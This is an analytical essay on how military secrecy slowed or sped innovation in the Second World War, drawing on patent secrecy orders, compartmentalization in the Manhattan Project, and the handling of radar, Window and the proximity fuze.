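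Distance had a similar effect. The loss in citations was clear among organizations more than 500 kilometers from the older patent's owner, but undetectable among those closer. People nearby can change jobs, share suppliers or meet at conferences, so they depend less on published documents.

All of this evidence comes from secrecy orders that officials eventually lifted, so it leaves out inventions that are still secret, which may be the most important. *Patent Secrecy and Defense Innovation* (Vernhes, 2025), a newer cross-national study, has the same problem. It finds that countries use patent secrecy more when they feel threatened and that secrecy lasts less than four years on average, but that average will be too low if some patents stay secret for decades.

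### Scientists cut off from the best research

Patents cover inventions, but much of what governments classify is closer to basic science. The First World War gives some idea of what happens when scientists lose access to each other's results. From 1914, journals from the other side arrived very late and organizers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from Germany and its former allies.

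*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used publications in 160 leading journals and found that the share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%, relative to work from their home country. It is more likely that scientists hadn't seen the new papers than that they refused to cite them out of patriotism, because citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way.

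The researchers then compared fields that had relied on the best foreign work with fields that had relied on the best work at home. American biochemists had depended on research from the other side, while American biologists had depended more on their own country's. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across the whole sample, scientists who lost access to the best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

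Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. A government that classifies a few excellent papers could therefore harm science more than you would expect from their number. The most productive scientists also lost the most output in absolute terms.

This study also provides some rare evidence about rivals, because the scientists who lost access were on opposite sides of a war. Cutting off a rival's scientists can slow them down, at least in fields where they depend on foreign results. But in this case both sides lost access at once. A leading country that hides its work gains most if its rival keeps publishing, and a rival that notices the secrecy has little reason to continue.

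Because the war also disrupted science in other ways, Iaria and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole side or a whole field. The result held when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also checked that the scientists who had relied on foreign research hadn't died in unusual numbers. But the boycott was cruder than classification because it cut off entire scientific communities, whereas a classified program withholds selected results and its scientists usually keep reading everyone else's.

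### From lost citations to lost time

The 41% figure measures the loss among inventions closely related to a secret one, and few inventions are secret in peacetime, so it would be a mistake to use it as the home program's slowdown in the formula for a country's lead. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued orders on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. Inventors who didn't follow up a secret antenna may also have done equally useful work on something else, which citation counts for antennas would miss.

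Gross did look at whole fields. The quarter of fields with the highest share of secret patents grew quickly before, during and after the war, except for a drop in 1946–48, after which they returned to their earlier growth. Secrecy might have caused the drop, but so might the end of military research contracts. There is no similar group of fields without secrecy orders for comparison, so the total harm to American invention is unknown.

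Some of the lost inventions may also have had little value. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2025) studies a reform that made patent applications widely accessible. Afterward, the share of patents that made only modest advances rose substantially, and some firms patented less and relied more on trade secrets. If openness mostly produces small improvements, a count of follow-on patents will overstate the harm from secrecy. Gross's finding that the loss appears at one or two citations, but not at four or more, also suggests that the lost inventions were mostly minor.

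Citations also don't measure most of what a government at war cares about, such as whether a weapon worked, how soon it reached the troops or whether the enemy lacked it. A secret radar set that entered service six months early might count as a failure by this measure if nobody patented an improvement to it. The results for contractors are the most relevant to secret programs, since these firms did the government's research, and they suggest that secrecy orders did little to hold back follow-on work. But they don't measure how fast the contractors' own teams worked.

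Gross excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, the most secret project of the war. Officials had exempted them from the mass release of 1945, so he had no way to compare long secrecy with short. Half of the project's patents took almost 12 years or longer to appear.

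## The atomic bomb: compartments and speed inside the Manhattan Project

The United States took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and for more than half of that time the government committed little to the effort. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and, from September 1942, three years of major commitment. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before that date and about $1.8 billion in the three years after it.

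In the summer of 1939, Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb (Department of Energy, *Leo Szilard*). Roosevelt set up the uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, and it first met that October. In its first report, the committee described an atomic bomb as a possibility and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide (Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, 1945). But for nearly two years it had no good reason to think that anyone could make a bomb small enough to use.

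General Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942. By June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, most of them in construction. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Another 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium in reactors. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received 4%, and other research received another 4%. The uranium and plutonium bombs needed different factories and designs, yet the Army dropped them within three days of each other.

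### The British report in Briggs's files

The missing idea was to use fast neutrons. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons would need pounds, not tons, of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium. They sent the result to the British government in a secret memorandum, and in July 1941 the government's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible.

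Ord writes that the American program didn't consider this kind of bomb for two years, until the British explained it. But Quist describes Gregory Breit as secretive about fast-neutron research, so some Americans had been studying the subject. The idea may never have reached the people who could have used it.

Britain sent the MAUD report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading Berkeley physicist, about the report, and they pressed the case in Washington. Ord's dates suggest that American scientists learned of the report's contents around September 1941, about two months after the British finished it.

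A two-month delay is not long. Briggs might have mislaid the report in an open program too, but someone else would probably have had a copy. The more important question is why the Americans hadn't reached the same conclusion themselves a year earlier.

In February 1944, Szilard prepared a long memo, *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime science. Szilard (1944) wrote that officials had stopped different uranium groups from freely exchanging views in the fall of 1940. He and the physicist Enrico Fermi were studying fission at Columbia University, where Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium. Columbia's contracts that November specified that Fermi and Szilard were not to learn about the centrifuge, one of the separation methods. Szilard had made measurements in 1939 that bore on how easily uranium-235 splits, but he was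 so discouraged that he never wrote them up. He thought that if Urey had known the result, they would have done the simple calculation that led to a small bomb.

This is much like Bostrom's model of an invention that needs several ideas, except that here the people who held the ideas worked a short walk apart. Szilard thought the British did better because a handful of their physicists could discuss fission and separation together. The British were also keeping the work secret, so the comparison is evidence against compartments but provides little evidence about whether the Americans should have published.

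It isn't conclusive evidence even of that, because a small group can overlook an idea without any rule against talking. The Germans also seem to have missed the fast-neutron bomb, while the Soviets worked out that fast neutrons were necessary.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard took his complaint to a Senate committee on December 10, 1945. Leviero (1945), in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* for the *New York Times*, reported that he blamed compartmentalization for an eighteen-month delay. The Associated Press gave the figure as "at least 18 months" and quoted Szilard's estimate that the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess". That is 15 to 17 months before Hiroshima, so the eighteen-month figure was approximate. The committee's chairman told an Army captain to get Groves a transcript in case he wanted to reply.

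Szilard's argument to the senators was mostly about the conclusion missed in 1940. He also said that security rules had kept Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a more efficient process.

He had a political reason to say this in 1945, but he had made much the same complaint to Bush's office nearly two years earlier, when there was no bill before Congress. The 1944 memo lists five delays that he knew about personally and attributed to compartments:

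- The Americans failed to see that a small uranium bomb was possible.
- Nobody told Szilard that Urey's project had a uranium compound that he could have used to make pure metal cheaply. He started on the method in the middle of 1942 instead of in 1941.
- In January 1942 officials told him and Fermi to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, who didn't yet have a clearance. Teller had become interested in how to set off a bomb, but dropped the subject until he joined Oppenheimer's project.
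- Szilard and Teller could not discuss plutonium freely, so they took six months longer to realize how pure it had to be.
- Engineers at Westinghouse who knew what the centrifuge was for couldn't tell the colleagues who controlled the facilities they needed.

The delay in making metal probably held up the first reactor. Szilard wrote that his Chicago laboratory achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, within two days of getting pure enough materials. Only the plutonium example includes a figure for the time lost. Szilard thought the largest loss was the inventions that frustrated scientists never made, though he admitted that nobody could yet measure it.

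Szilard also described what people in Chicago called the "question-answer game". The chemical company Du Pont was building the Hanford reactors, and he imagined it asking the Chicago scientists how far apart the reactors should be for safety. If the scientists knew nothing beyond that question, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. If they could see the whole problem, they would weigh the extra safety against the roads, railways and months it would require. Du Pont did space the reactors ten miles apart.

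Much of the memo is about other problems. Szilard blamed a shortage of money for delays up to December 1941. He thought the Army had lost four months by choosing an engineering firm that couldn't do the job, and that officials had lost another five by moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. In June 1940 officials had dissolved an advisory committee of scientists after a single meeting because some members had not been citizens for long enough. Szilard saw the same distrust of scientists behind all of this, but a better manager could have avoided most of it without relaxing secrecy. But in his 1945 testimony, as Leviero reported it, Szilard blamed compartments for the entire delay.

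### What Groves got from compartments

Szilard's memo contains a good test of Groves's claim that scientists who saw the whole project would have wasted their time, though Szilard didn't intend it as one. In September 1942 a directive told the Chicago laboratory to drop any reactor cooling system that would not be ready in time to make useful amounts of plutonium by the spring of 1944. The officially favored system used helium. Eugene Wigner kept working on water cooling with help from one engineer, which Szilard says was possible only because people disobeyed the directive. By February 1943 Du Pont had discovered the problems with helium and switched to Wigner's design, which would not have been available if everyone had kept to their assigned work.

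Still, Szilard had been promoting a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth since 1940, and the project managed without it. He wanted managers to let 10 to 20% of the scientific staff work on whatever they considered essential. That seems a small share of the staff given what happened with water cooling, but the risk of distraction that concerned Groves was real.

Secrecy may also have kept outsiders from interfering, as General Nichols argued. *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the program, calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let managers make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. They fixed factory designs before the research was finished and skipped pilot plants, the small trial factories normally built between the laboratory stage and full production. These shortcuts led to shutdowns and constant troubleshooting when the full-scale plants started up. A congressional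 hearing might have stopped such a gamble, or at least slowed it down.

But Groves's power also came from the president's backing. On his first day he demanded the highest priority for materials, and the official in charge laughed and started to walk away. Groves said he would have to tell the president that this official disagreed with him about the most important project of the war, and he got a letter granting the priority. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, takes the story from the historian Stanley Goldberg, who was then writing a biography of Groves. The head of a publicly announced project could have made the same threat if Roosevelt had backed it. Secrecy protected Groves from Congress and the press more than from other officials competing for steel and copper.

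Goldberg thought that earlier writers had underrated Groves, whom he called "a genius at putting large organizations together". Groves divided an enormous job into manageable pieces and then fitted them together. The Nuclear Museum describes him as the only person who knew about the entire project. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components. The budget is consistent with this, since 80% of it went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and a carpenter at Hanford would not have worked faster if he had known about plutonium.

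Discussing the Soviet program, Wellerstein likewise guessed that getting some kind of bomb is mostly a matter of "throwing resources at the problem, as opposed to being terribly clever". If so, compartments that kept clever people apart would have slowed the Americans less than Szilard believed. But budget shares can understate how much scientists mattered. Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire but very scarce, and that no country could have found many more elite ones before the war ended. Groves therefore couldn't use money to replace the time that scientists like Fermi lost to secrecy.

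Ord distinguishes work that needs insight from work that needs "grind", steady progress that a government can buy with money and labor. Compartments mainly harm insight. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the gossip of scientists was "the lifeblood of physics", but he also called the wartime work a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known" (Time's *Terribly More Terrible*). Szilard and Groves could both have been right. Szilard's best example dates from 1940 and 1941, when a few dozen people were looking for an idea and Groves was not yet involved. Groves was mainly defending how he ran a construction job.

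### Free discussion inside a fence

Groves had wanted to apply compartments inside Los Alamos as well, but he gave way there, where the work needed a great deal of insight. In April 1943 Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over the security rules. He told Oppenheimer that they meant trying to do an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back" (Seidel, *Here's your damned organization chart*).

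A month later the laboratory began a weekly colloquium, which the physicist Hans Bethe had suggested. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people would keep secrets better if they understood why the secrets mattered. They compromised by keeping technicians out and banning any discussion of production schedules or of engineering details from Oak Ridge and Chicago. Los Alamos badly needed some of that information, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. By June, Oppenheimer was also giving written material to anyone whose work it would help, and he did not regulate conversation.

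The Army compensated for this by restricting contact with the outside. Guards watched a fence topped with barbed wire, censors read the mail from December 1943, and until late 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Even so, two of the scientists inside were Soviet spies.

Veterans remembered the colloquia as very useful. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven recalls that group leaders described the problems they were stuck on, and that people with no connection to a problem very often came up with something important. Haskell Sheinberg remembers speakers ending with an appeal for help. These are fond memories from long afterward, and neither man gives a dated example. David Kaiser, a historian at MIT, describes a stronger belief, that the project "simply could not succeed" without such meetings. This is hard to check because there was no comparable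 laboratory that went without them.

In 1944 the laboratory learned that its planned plutonium bomb would go off too early and fizzle, so it had to change to implosion, a much harder design. Ord says it could do this in time because someone had already thought of implosion before the problem appeared, and because the laboratory had three people whose help was probably indispensable (the mathematician John von Neumann, Teller, and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky). Diven and Sheinberg don't connect the colloquia with the change. Free discussion probably helped in a less dramatic way, because staff in other groups could already know about implosion and its difficulties when the laboratory suddenly needed them to work on it.

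Teller's case is the best comparison we have. Under the rules of January 1942, he stopped working on how to set off a bomb because colleagues couldn't talk to him, but at Los Alamos he ran the colloquia. By then he also had a clearance, a salary and a laboratory of people working on the same thing, so the change in rules may not explain all of the difference.

More information might not always have helped. Ord suspects that if physicists had foreseen the problem with plutonium at the beginning, they might have given up on the plutonium bomb. By 1944 the Hanford reactors were nearly finished, and abandoning them would have been much harder.

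Borpujari (2021), in *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation*, argues that the project succeeded partly by sharing some of the secret with the people working on it. Borpujari cites earlier research on high-technology firms, which found that employees who had both access to secrets and strict rules for handling them felt more obliged to protect them than employees without access. Oppenheimer had made the same argument to Groves. In Chicago, by contrast, Szilard thought you could plot the scientists' morale by counting the office lights on after dinner, and he wrote that "at present the lights are out."

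### Why only one country finished in time

Five countries worked on a bomb during the war, and Ord compares how far each government committed itself and what its scientists got wrong.

| Program | Commitment | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from September 1942 | Missed the fast-neutron bomb for two years |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Measured graphite incorrectly |
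| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Measured graphite incorrectly, apparently missed the fast-neutron bomb, and used a poor reactor layout until February 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Official program from 1939, cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | Had little uranium and considered only a poor reactor layout until 1943 |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | Had little uranium |

Commitment explains most of the result. No other government came close to spending what the Americans did. In 1943 the Soviet program had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and Japan's had about 100 researchers. Talent also mattered, and some of it moved to the Allied side when Hitler drove Jewish scientists out of Europe. Only one of the five programs succeeded, and it had both the most money and the most talent, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

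Secrecy is therefore unlikely to have decided who finished first. All five governments kept their programs secret to some degree. The Soviet government was the most relaxed about secrecy of those Ord describes. When a visiting physicist got lost looking for its laboratory in Moscow, a child directed him to the place "where they're making the atomic bomb".

Germany does show how poor communication can hurt a program. Wellerstein, interviewed for *Innovation Through Teamwork*, says that the Germans had many small teams, some of them very good, but no central committee. American physicists worked with chemists, who knew about the impurities that spoil graphite. German physicists generally didn't, and the program never discovered its mistake about graphite. Wellerstein attributes this to disorganization. The case supports Szilard's view of how scientists lose time, but it also shows that specialists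 can end up isolated from one another without security officers separating them. The American program was compartmentalized, yet its chemists and physicists solved the graphite problem together.

Secrecy could still have affected the date, because governments decide what to commit to based on what they know. Ord counts the mere fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets of the period, since no government wanted to spend a fortune on something that might not work. The Americans committed to the project after Oliphant and Lawrence brought Washington the British conclusion that a bomb was feasible. If compartments kept American scientists from reaching that conclusion sooner, they may have delayed funding as well as research.

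It is unclear how much sooner the money would have come. About a year passed between Oliphant's visit and what Ord counts as major commitment. Szilard himself says that funding became adequate in January 1942, the month after the United States entered the war. A group at Columbia with the right calculation in late 1940 would have had to persuade a country at peace. It might also have needed to underestimate the cost, as the MAUD committee did when it priced a uranium plant at $20 million. The American plants cost over 40 times that, and a more accurate estimate might have led the government to reject the idea.

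### Testing Szilard's estimate

If Szilard was right that the Americans could have known in the fall of 1940 what they learned in the fall of 1941, and every later step had also come a year earlier, the first bombs would have been ready around August 1944, two months after the Allied landings in Normandy. Szilard's date of spring 1944 would require saving another three to five months. Even a full year is a generous assumption, given how slowly the government acted on the British report.

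The other delays on his list can't just be added to that year. They affected different parts of the project, often at the same time, and some may not have changed the finishing date. For example, he lost six months in realizing how pure plutonium had to be, but in February 1944 the Hanford reactors were still four months from their planned start, so the chemists may have had time to catch up.

The Americans abandoned the centrifuge during the war. Afterward, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got it to work with fairly minor changes, and it turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than other methods. So Szilard was right that the project was missing something important. But British and Soviet teams gave up on the centrifuge too, and Ord blames the American and Soviet failures on settling too early on a basic design. If more people had seen the problem, they might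 have found a better design, or they might have settled on the same one.

Szilard's poor technical forecasts are a reason to be cautious about his guesses. In the same memo he gave both the main Oak Ridge separation plant and the Hanford reactors no better than even odds of working. The uranium program came to rely on the plant, and the reactors made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. He also insisted that no scientist had ever betrayed his government in wartime, when Klaus Fuchs was already passing British atomic secrets to Moscow.

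A historian could test parts of Szilard's eighteen-month estimate with dated documents. Szilard says he recorded the plutonium delay in a memo to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and letters and contracts could show when each group learned of the uranium compound or the 1939 measurements. The known dates make it believable that several months were lost, perhaps as much as a year, mostly before Groves arrived. The rest of the eighteen months depends on inventions that nobody made, and documents can't show how soon someone would have made them.

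## Radar: sharing between allies and weapons held back to keep them secret

Radar gives historians more to compare than the atomic bomb, which only one country finished during the war. Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan all had at least crude radar sets by 1940, and they handled their secrets differently.

A radar set sends out radio waves and measures how long their echoes take to return, which gives the distance to the object that reflected them. Shorter waves give a sharper picture and allow smaller antennas, which are easier to fit in an aircraft. But in the 1930s engineers struggled to generate powerful waves only a few centimeters long. John Randall and Harry Boot solved that problem at the University of Birmingham in early 1940, when they built the cavity magnetron, a small copper device.

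### Parallel secret programs in the 1930s

Germany had the best radar equipment before the war, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a history written for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Britain had cruder sets but the better air defense. Hugh Dowding, who ran research and development for the Royal Air Force, insisted that officers and civilian scientists work side by side. From 1936 they spent two years practicing how to turn radar reports into orders that a fighter pilot could use in time. The Germans, by contrast, sent their radar reports through their ground observers' slow telephone network.

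In the United States the Army and the Navy developed radar separately. By 1940 both had large sets in service, but neither had one small enough for an aircraft, and American work on centimeter waves had stalled for lack of power. In 1938 the Navy's Bureau of Engineering hired the electronics company RCA to build a competitor to the Naval Research Laboratory's set, and kept the project secret from the Navy's own engineers. In trials in January 1939, the laboratory's set detected planes 48 miles away, while RCA's worked poorly beyond five. RCA then manufactured the laboratory's design. The duplication was a reasonable precaution because it gave the Navy an alternative in case its own laboratory failed.

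Secrecy was probably not the main reason for the slow American start on radar. According to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, the Navy encouraged its researchers but gave them no extra money, and they worked on radar only part-time. Americans felt safe behind two oceans, so they had little reason to hurry.

British officials considered Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls security risks and kept them off radar work, which had the useful side effect of leaving them free to work on the uranium bomb.

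### The Tizard Mission

In July 1940 Britain offered to exchange technical secrets with the United States, which was still neutral. Britain wanted better relations and the use of American factories, because its own were fully occupied with the war. In September a delegation organized by Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, brought over a cavity magnetron. Bell Laboratories quickly put it into production.

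The visitors met Alfred Loomis's committee on microwaves (radio waves of a few centimeters), which was part of Vannevar Bush's new National Defense Research Committee. Together they laid out the basic American program within three weeks, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Lincoln Laboratory. The Radiation Laboratory opened at MIT that October with about thirty people and had nearly 4,000 by 1945. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* says it was larger than the British effort within months, was delivering equipment steadily by 1943, and produced about half of the war's radar designs. In April 1942, for example, the US Navy started a night-fighting project with custom sets from MIT. The Navy commissioned its first night-fighter squadron within a year and sent it to the Solomon Islands in August 1943.

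Some of this would have happened without the British. Bush's committee already had money and the president's support, and it would surely have put scientists to work on centimeter radar. But the Americans lacked a strong enough source of microwave power until the British gave them the magnetron. The delegation also urged them to concentrate on microwaves and to put the work in one large civilian laboratory, as Britain had done. The exchange therefore probably saved a good deal of time, though it is hard to say how much. Japanese engineers invented cavity magnetrons on their own, according to Weapons and Warfare's *10 cm mark 2 model 2*, so an American might have done so before long.

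The exchange continued after the delegation went home. Kenneth Bainbridge of the Radiation Laboratory went to Britain in March 1941 to study British radar (Wikipedia's *British Branch of the Radiation Laboratory*). American naval schools taught the British vocabulary for directing fighters and the British system for numbering incoming raids. Britain's experience of using radar may have been as useful as the hardware. At Pearl Harbor in December 1941, an American radar crew tracked the Japanese aircraft for almost half an hour, but the inexperienced officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers.

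All of this sharing took place in secret. The laboratory's founders chose the word "radiation" for its name because they thought it wouldn't suggest classified work, according to *My Years with Julian Schwinger* (2018). People inside the laboratory seem to have shared results fairly freely. The theorist Julian Schwinger lectured to other staff on his research, and his colleague David Saxon transcribed many of the lectures and had them copied. These lectures came toward the end of the war, so they are weak evidence about the laboratory's first years. The historian James Phinney Baxter credited the laboratory's success partly to close contact with the Army, the Navy and the British. Gross and Sampat, who studied the wartime research office that funded the laboratory, also emphasize coordination with the people who would use the results.

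The Tizard Mission is good evidence that allies can move faster by pooling secrets, and it shows that a government can share widely without publishing. But it doesn't show what would have happened if Britain had published the magnetron's design in 1940. Publication would have helped the Americans just as much, but it would also have helped the Germans a great deal.

### Services that hid radar from each other

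By early 1936, the German navy had a radar set that could detect an aircraft 28 kilometers away. It didn't tell the Luftwaffe, the German air force, which had the most use for radar. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, found out at a demonstration in July 1938 and was furious. The navy replied that the Luftwaffe could invent its own radar. The Luftwaffe bought the navy's model anyway, and for the rest of the war the navy tried to obstruct its dealings with the manufacturer.

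Because of this secrecy, the Luftwaffe lost up to two and a half years of preparation. The navy also hurt itself by refusing to put manuals and circuit diagrams aboard some of its first ships with radar. The set on the *Graf Spee* failed in October 1939, early in the ship's raiding cruise, and took a week to repair. But Germany's most damaging mistake, ending research on centimeter waves in January 1939, had little to do with secrecy. Officials ended the research because they were short of engineers and had no generator with enough power. They then saw little need for improvement until British bombing in 1942 showed them how far they had fallen behind.

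Japan's army and navy separated their work even more completely. Each needed permission to pass on information about the other's radar sets, and manufacturers had to keep separate development and production staffs for each service. The services built independent air defense networks and used different frequencies to identify friendly aircraft. When they tried to standardize the frequencies, they lost the ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

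Japanese engineers faced further restrictions within each program. A company might design one component without knowing how it would fit with the rest. Civilian scientists couldn't board the warships that carried their radar sets, and nobody told civilian engineers how the equipment had performed in battle. These restrictions are a clearer case of harm from compartmentalization than most of Szilard's examples, because engineers need reports of failures to fix them.

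It is hard to say how much of Japan's weakness in radar came from secrecy. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calls rivalry between the services the most significant obstacle, but it also cites postwar American assessments that ranked the high command's failure to appreciate radar first. Japanese commanders preferred to attack and thought of radar as defensive, and the navy trusted its excellent optics and night tactics. Japan also had too few researchers. One estimate put its research staff at 5 to 10% of what the Americans considered necessary for a full program.

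In March 1944 the navy minister put all naval radar research under one new department. The affected units objected that their problem was a lack of qualified people and material. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but neither the new department nor another reorganization a year later produced noticeable progress. By then bombing had destroyed or displaced most of the factories that made microwave equipment, so the reforms had little chance of working.

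Germany gave Japan little help with radar because it feared that anything it shared would end up in Allied hands. From late 1943 it shared only what it believed the Allies already knew. It did supply complete specifications for the Würzburg, a good radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, but Japan built only three and got one into operation. Better information couldn't make up for Japan's lack of factories and vacuum tubes. The Americans had both when Tizard's delegation brought them the magnetron, which is one reason they benefited so much from it.

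Britain also had separate radar programs. The Royal Navy insisted on its own laboratory in 1935, and the War Office didn't want scientists working closely with army officers. This separation hurt British gun-aiming radar, but the country still had an effective air defense when it needed one. Some separation seems to have been tolerable as long as the people running the most important system could talk to each other.

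### Window and the fear of retaliation

So far the delays have been in research. Governments also delayed using finished weapons, because using a weapon shows the enemy that it exists.

In late 1941 Britain developed Window, strips of aluminum foil that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. A single packet of the American version could produce an echo the size of a B-17 bomber (Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023)). Britain planned to use Window in May 1942 but postponed it for fear that the Germans would copy it and blind British radar. The commanders of Britain's fighters and anti-aircraft guns led the opposition, according to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*. New radars that could detect aircraft through the foil began to arrive late in 1942, but the chiefs of staff then objected that the Luftwaffe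 might use foil to disrupt the invasion of Sicily. Churchill approved Window on July 15, 1943, and bombers first dropped it on the night of July 24 over Hamburg, where German searchlights swung about wildly and the guns fired blind.

The Germans had their own foil and had held it back for the same reason, as the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains, so each side was keeping a secret that the other already knew. Germany went further than Britain and forbade research into the foil's properties, in case knowing more led someone to use it. Not dropping foil was sensible for a country under heavy bombing, but banning the research left German radar crews without a defense. Britain used the delay to develop radars that could cope with foil.

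The Germans recovered fairly quickly. By the end of 1943 they had modified about 1,500 Würzburgs so that skilled operators could distinguish aircraft from foil. A contributor to the aviation forum thread *Chief of Chaff dies* says German bombers dropped their own foil over Britain in January 1944. By then the British had the new radars, so they were better prepared for the retaliation they had feared.

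The British waited fourteen months to use Window, the foil that could blind radar. They had a good reason in the spring of 1942, when their own night fighters and ground controllers depended on radar vulnerable to it. That reason was weaker by 1943. German raids on Britain had been few and ineffective since May 1941, while British bombers were attacking Germany in growing numbers, so Window was likely to help Britain more than Germany. But many British night fighters still carried the older radar in 1943. The British could also expect to lose much of Window's benefit once the Germans adapted, so part of what they lost by waiting was a few months of effective use earlier in the war.

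### Flying the magnetron over enemy land

The British had a similar worry about H2S, a radar that used the magnetron to show bomber crews the ground at night or through cloud. Officials hesitated to fly it over enemy territory because the magnetron's copper block was likely to survive a crash. On February 2, 1943, during the second bombing mission with H2S, the Germans brought down a bomber near Rotterdam and recovered its set.

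The Germans finished a report on the wreckage within weeks, and within six months they were ready to test a copy of H2S, the radar British crews used to find their targets. About 3,000 scientific staff worked on what they could learn from crashed British bombers. By the end of 1943 German night fighters had a receiver that let them find bombers by homing in on their H2S transmissions. The winter of 1943–44 was the most successful period of the war for German night fighters.

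Even so, the Germans didn't catch up until late 1944, and by then they had too few aircraft to carry the new radars. The crash also showed them that powerful centimeter radar worked well enough to use in combat. They had given up on it in 1939, and a description of the parts would not have shown them that it worked. As with the atomic bomb, the fact that it was feasible was itself a valuable secret.

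If the British had waited for a magnetron that a crew could reliably destroy, they might have kept their secret longer, but their bombers would have kept missing targets in bad weather. The early loss is not a fair test of the decision not to wait, since the next crash might have come months later.

### The proximity fuze

An ordinary anti-aircraft shell had to hit its target or explode at a preset time. The proximity fuze used a tiny radio in the shell's nose to detonate the shell when it came close to an aircraft. Scientists in several countries had the idea, but only the Allies mass-produced a working fuze. The American program began in the summer of 1940 under the physicist Merle Tuve.

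General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, and other generals advised against developing the proximity fuze. They feared that the enemy would copy or jam it, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. The Allies had many bombers over Europe, so they had more to lose than Germany if both sides had the fuze. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the joint American and British war effort, forbade its use anywhere the enemy could recover one (Allen). It could be used at sea, where a dud would sink. The cruiser USS *Helena* scored the fuze's first combat success on January 5, 1943, shooting down a Japanese dive bomber south of Guadalcanal (NavWeaps). The Allies did not approve the fuze for land targets on the European continent until October 1944, 21 months after the *Helena*'s success.

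The restriction caused only part of the 21-month wait. Officials had decided in 1941 that the US Navy needed the fuze most and should get it first, followed by the Royal Navy and then the two armies (Defense Media Network), so ground forces would have waited for some of that time even without the rule. When army gunners were allowed to use the fuze in October 1944, the Germans had little time left to respond. They collected fragments during the Battle of the Bulge that winter but couldn't work out the design before the war ended.

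The Germans might have managed to copy the fuze with another year and a half. They had copied H2S in six months, but they had a more complete wreck to work from, and the fuze was unusually hard to manufacture. Of the three weapons, the fuze best supports the case for holding a weapon back, because the Allies could use it at sea in the meantime with little risk of losing the secret.

Secrecy about the fuze also hid a weakness from its users. An engineer named Salisbury took only two weeks to build a jammer that set the fuzes off about 4,000 feet from their targets, according to the World War II Database's *VT fuze file photo*. Bush kept this result more secret than the fuze itself because he believed the military would never use the fuze if it knew about the jammer. His decision may have kept excessive caution from blocking a valuable weapon. But the officers who had to weigh the risk of jamming,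 which Arnold's side had raised, didn't have the best evidence about it.

### Publishing the results after 1945

In the fall of 1944 the physicist Isidor Rabi, an associate director of the Radiation Laboratory, worried about what would happen to its knowledge when the staff left. He thought that five years of radar research had produced about twenty years of normal progress in fields such as antennas and microwave circuits. Without a written record, only Bell Laboratories would still have all of it (Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory Series*). The laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and its staff wrote up the formerly classified results in a 28-volume series. According to the series foreword, a chronology alone would not have been enough to help later researchers.

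Microwave technology did well after the war. Former staff and their ideas contributed to the electronics firms along Route 128, the highway around Boston. *On Tomonaga's Theory of Split-Anode Magnetrons* (2016) describes how the physicist Willis Lamb used leftover microwave equipment in 1947 to measure a tiny shift in the energy levels of hydrogen. In its 1970 study of secrecy, the Defense Science Board credited the release of wartime results with increasing the American lead in microwave electronics.

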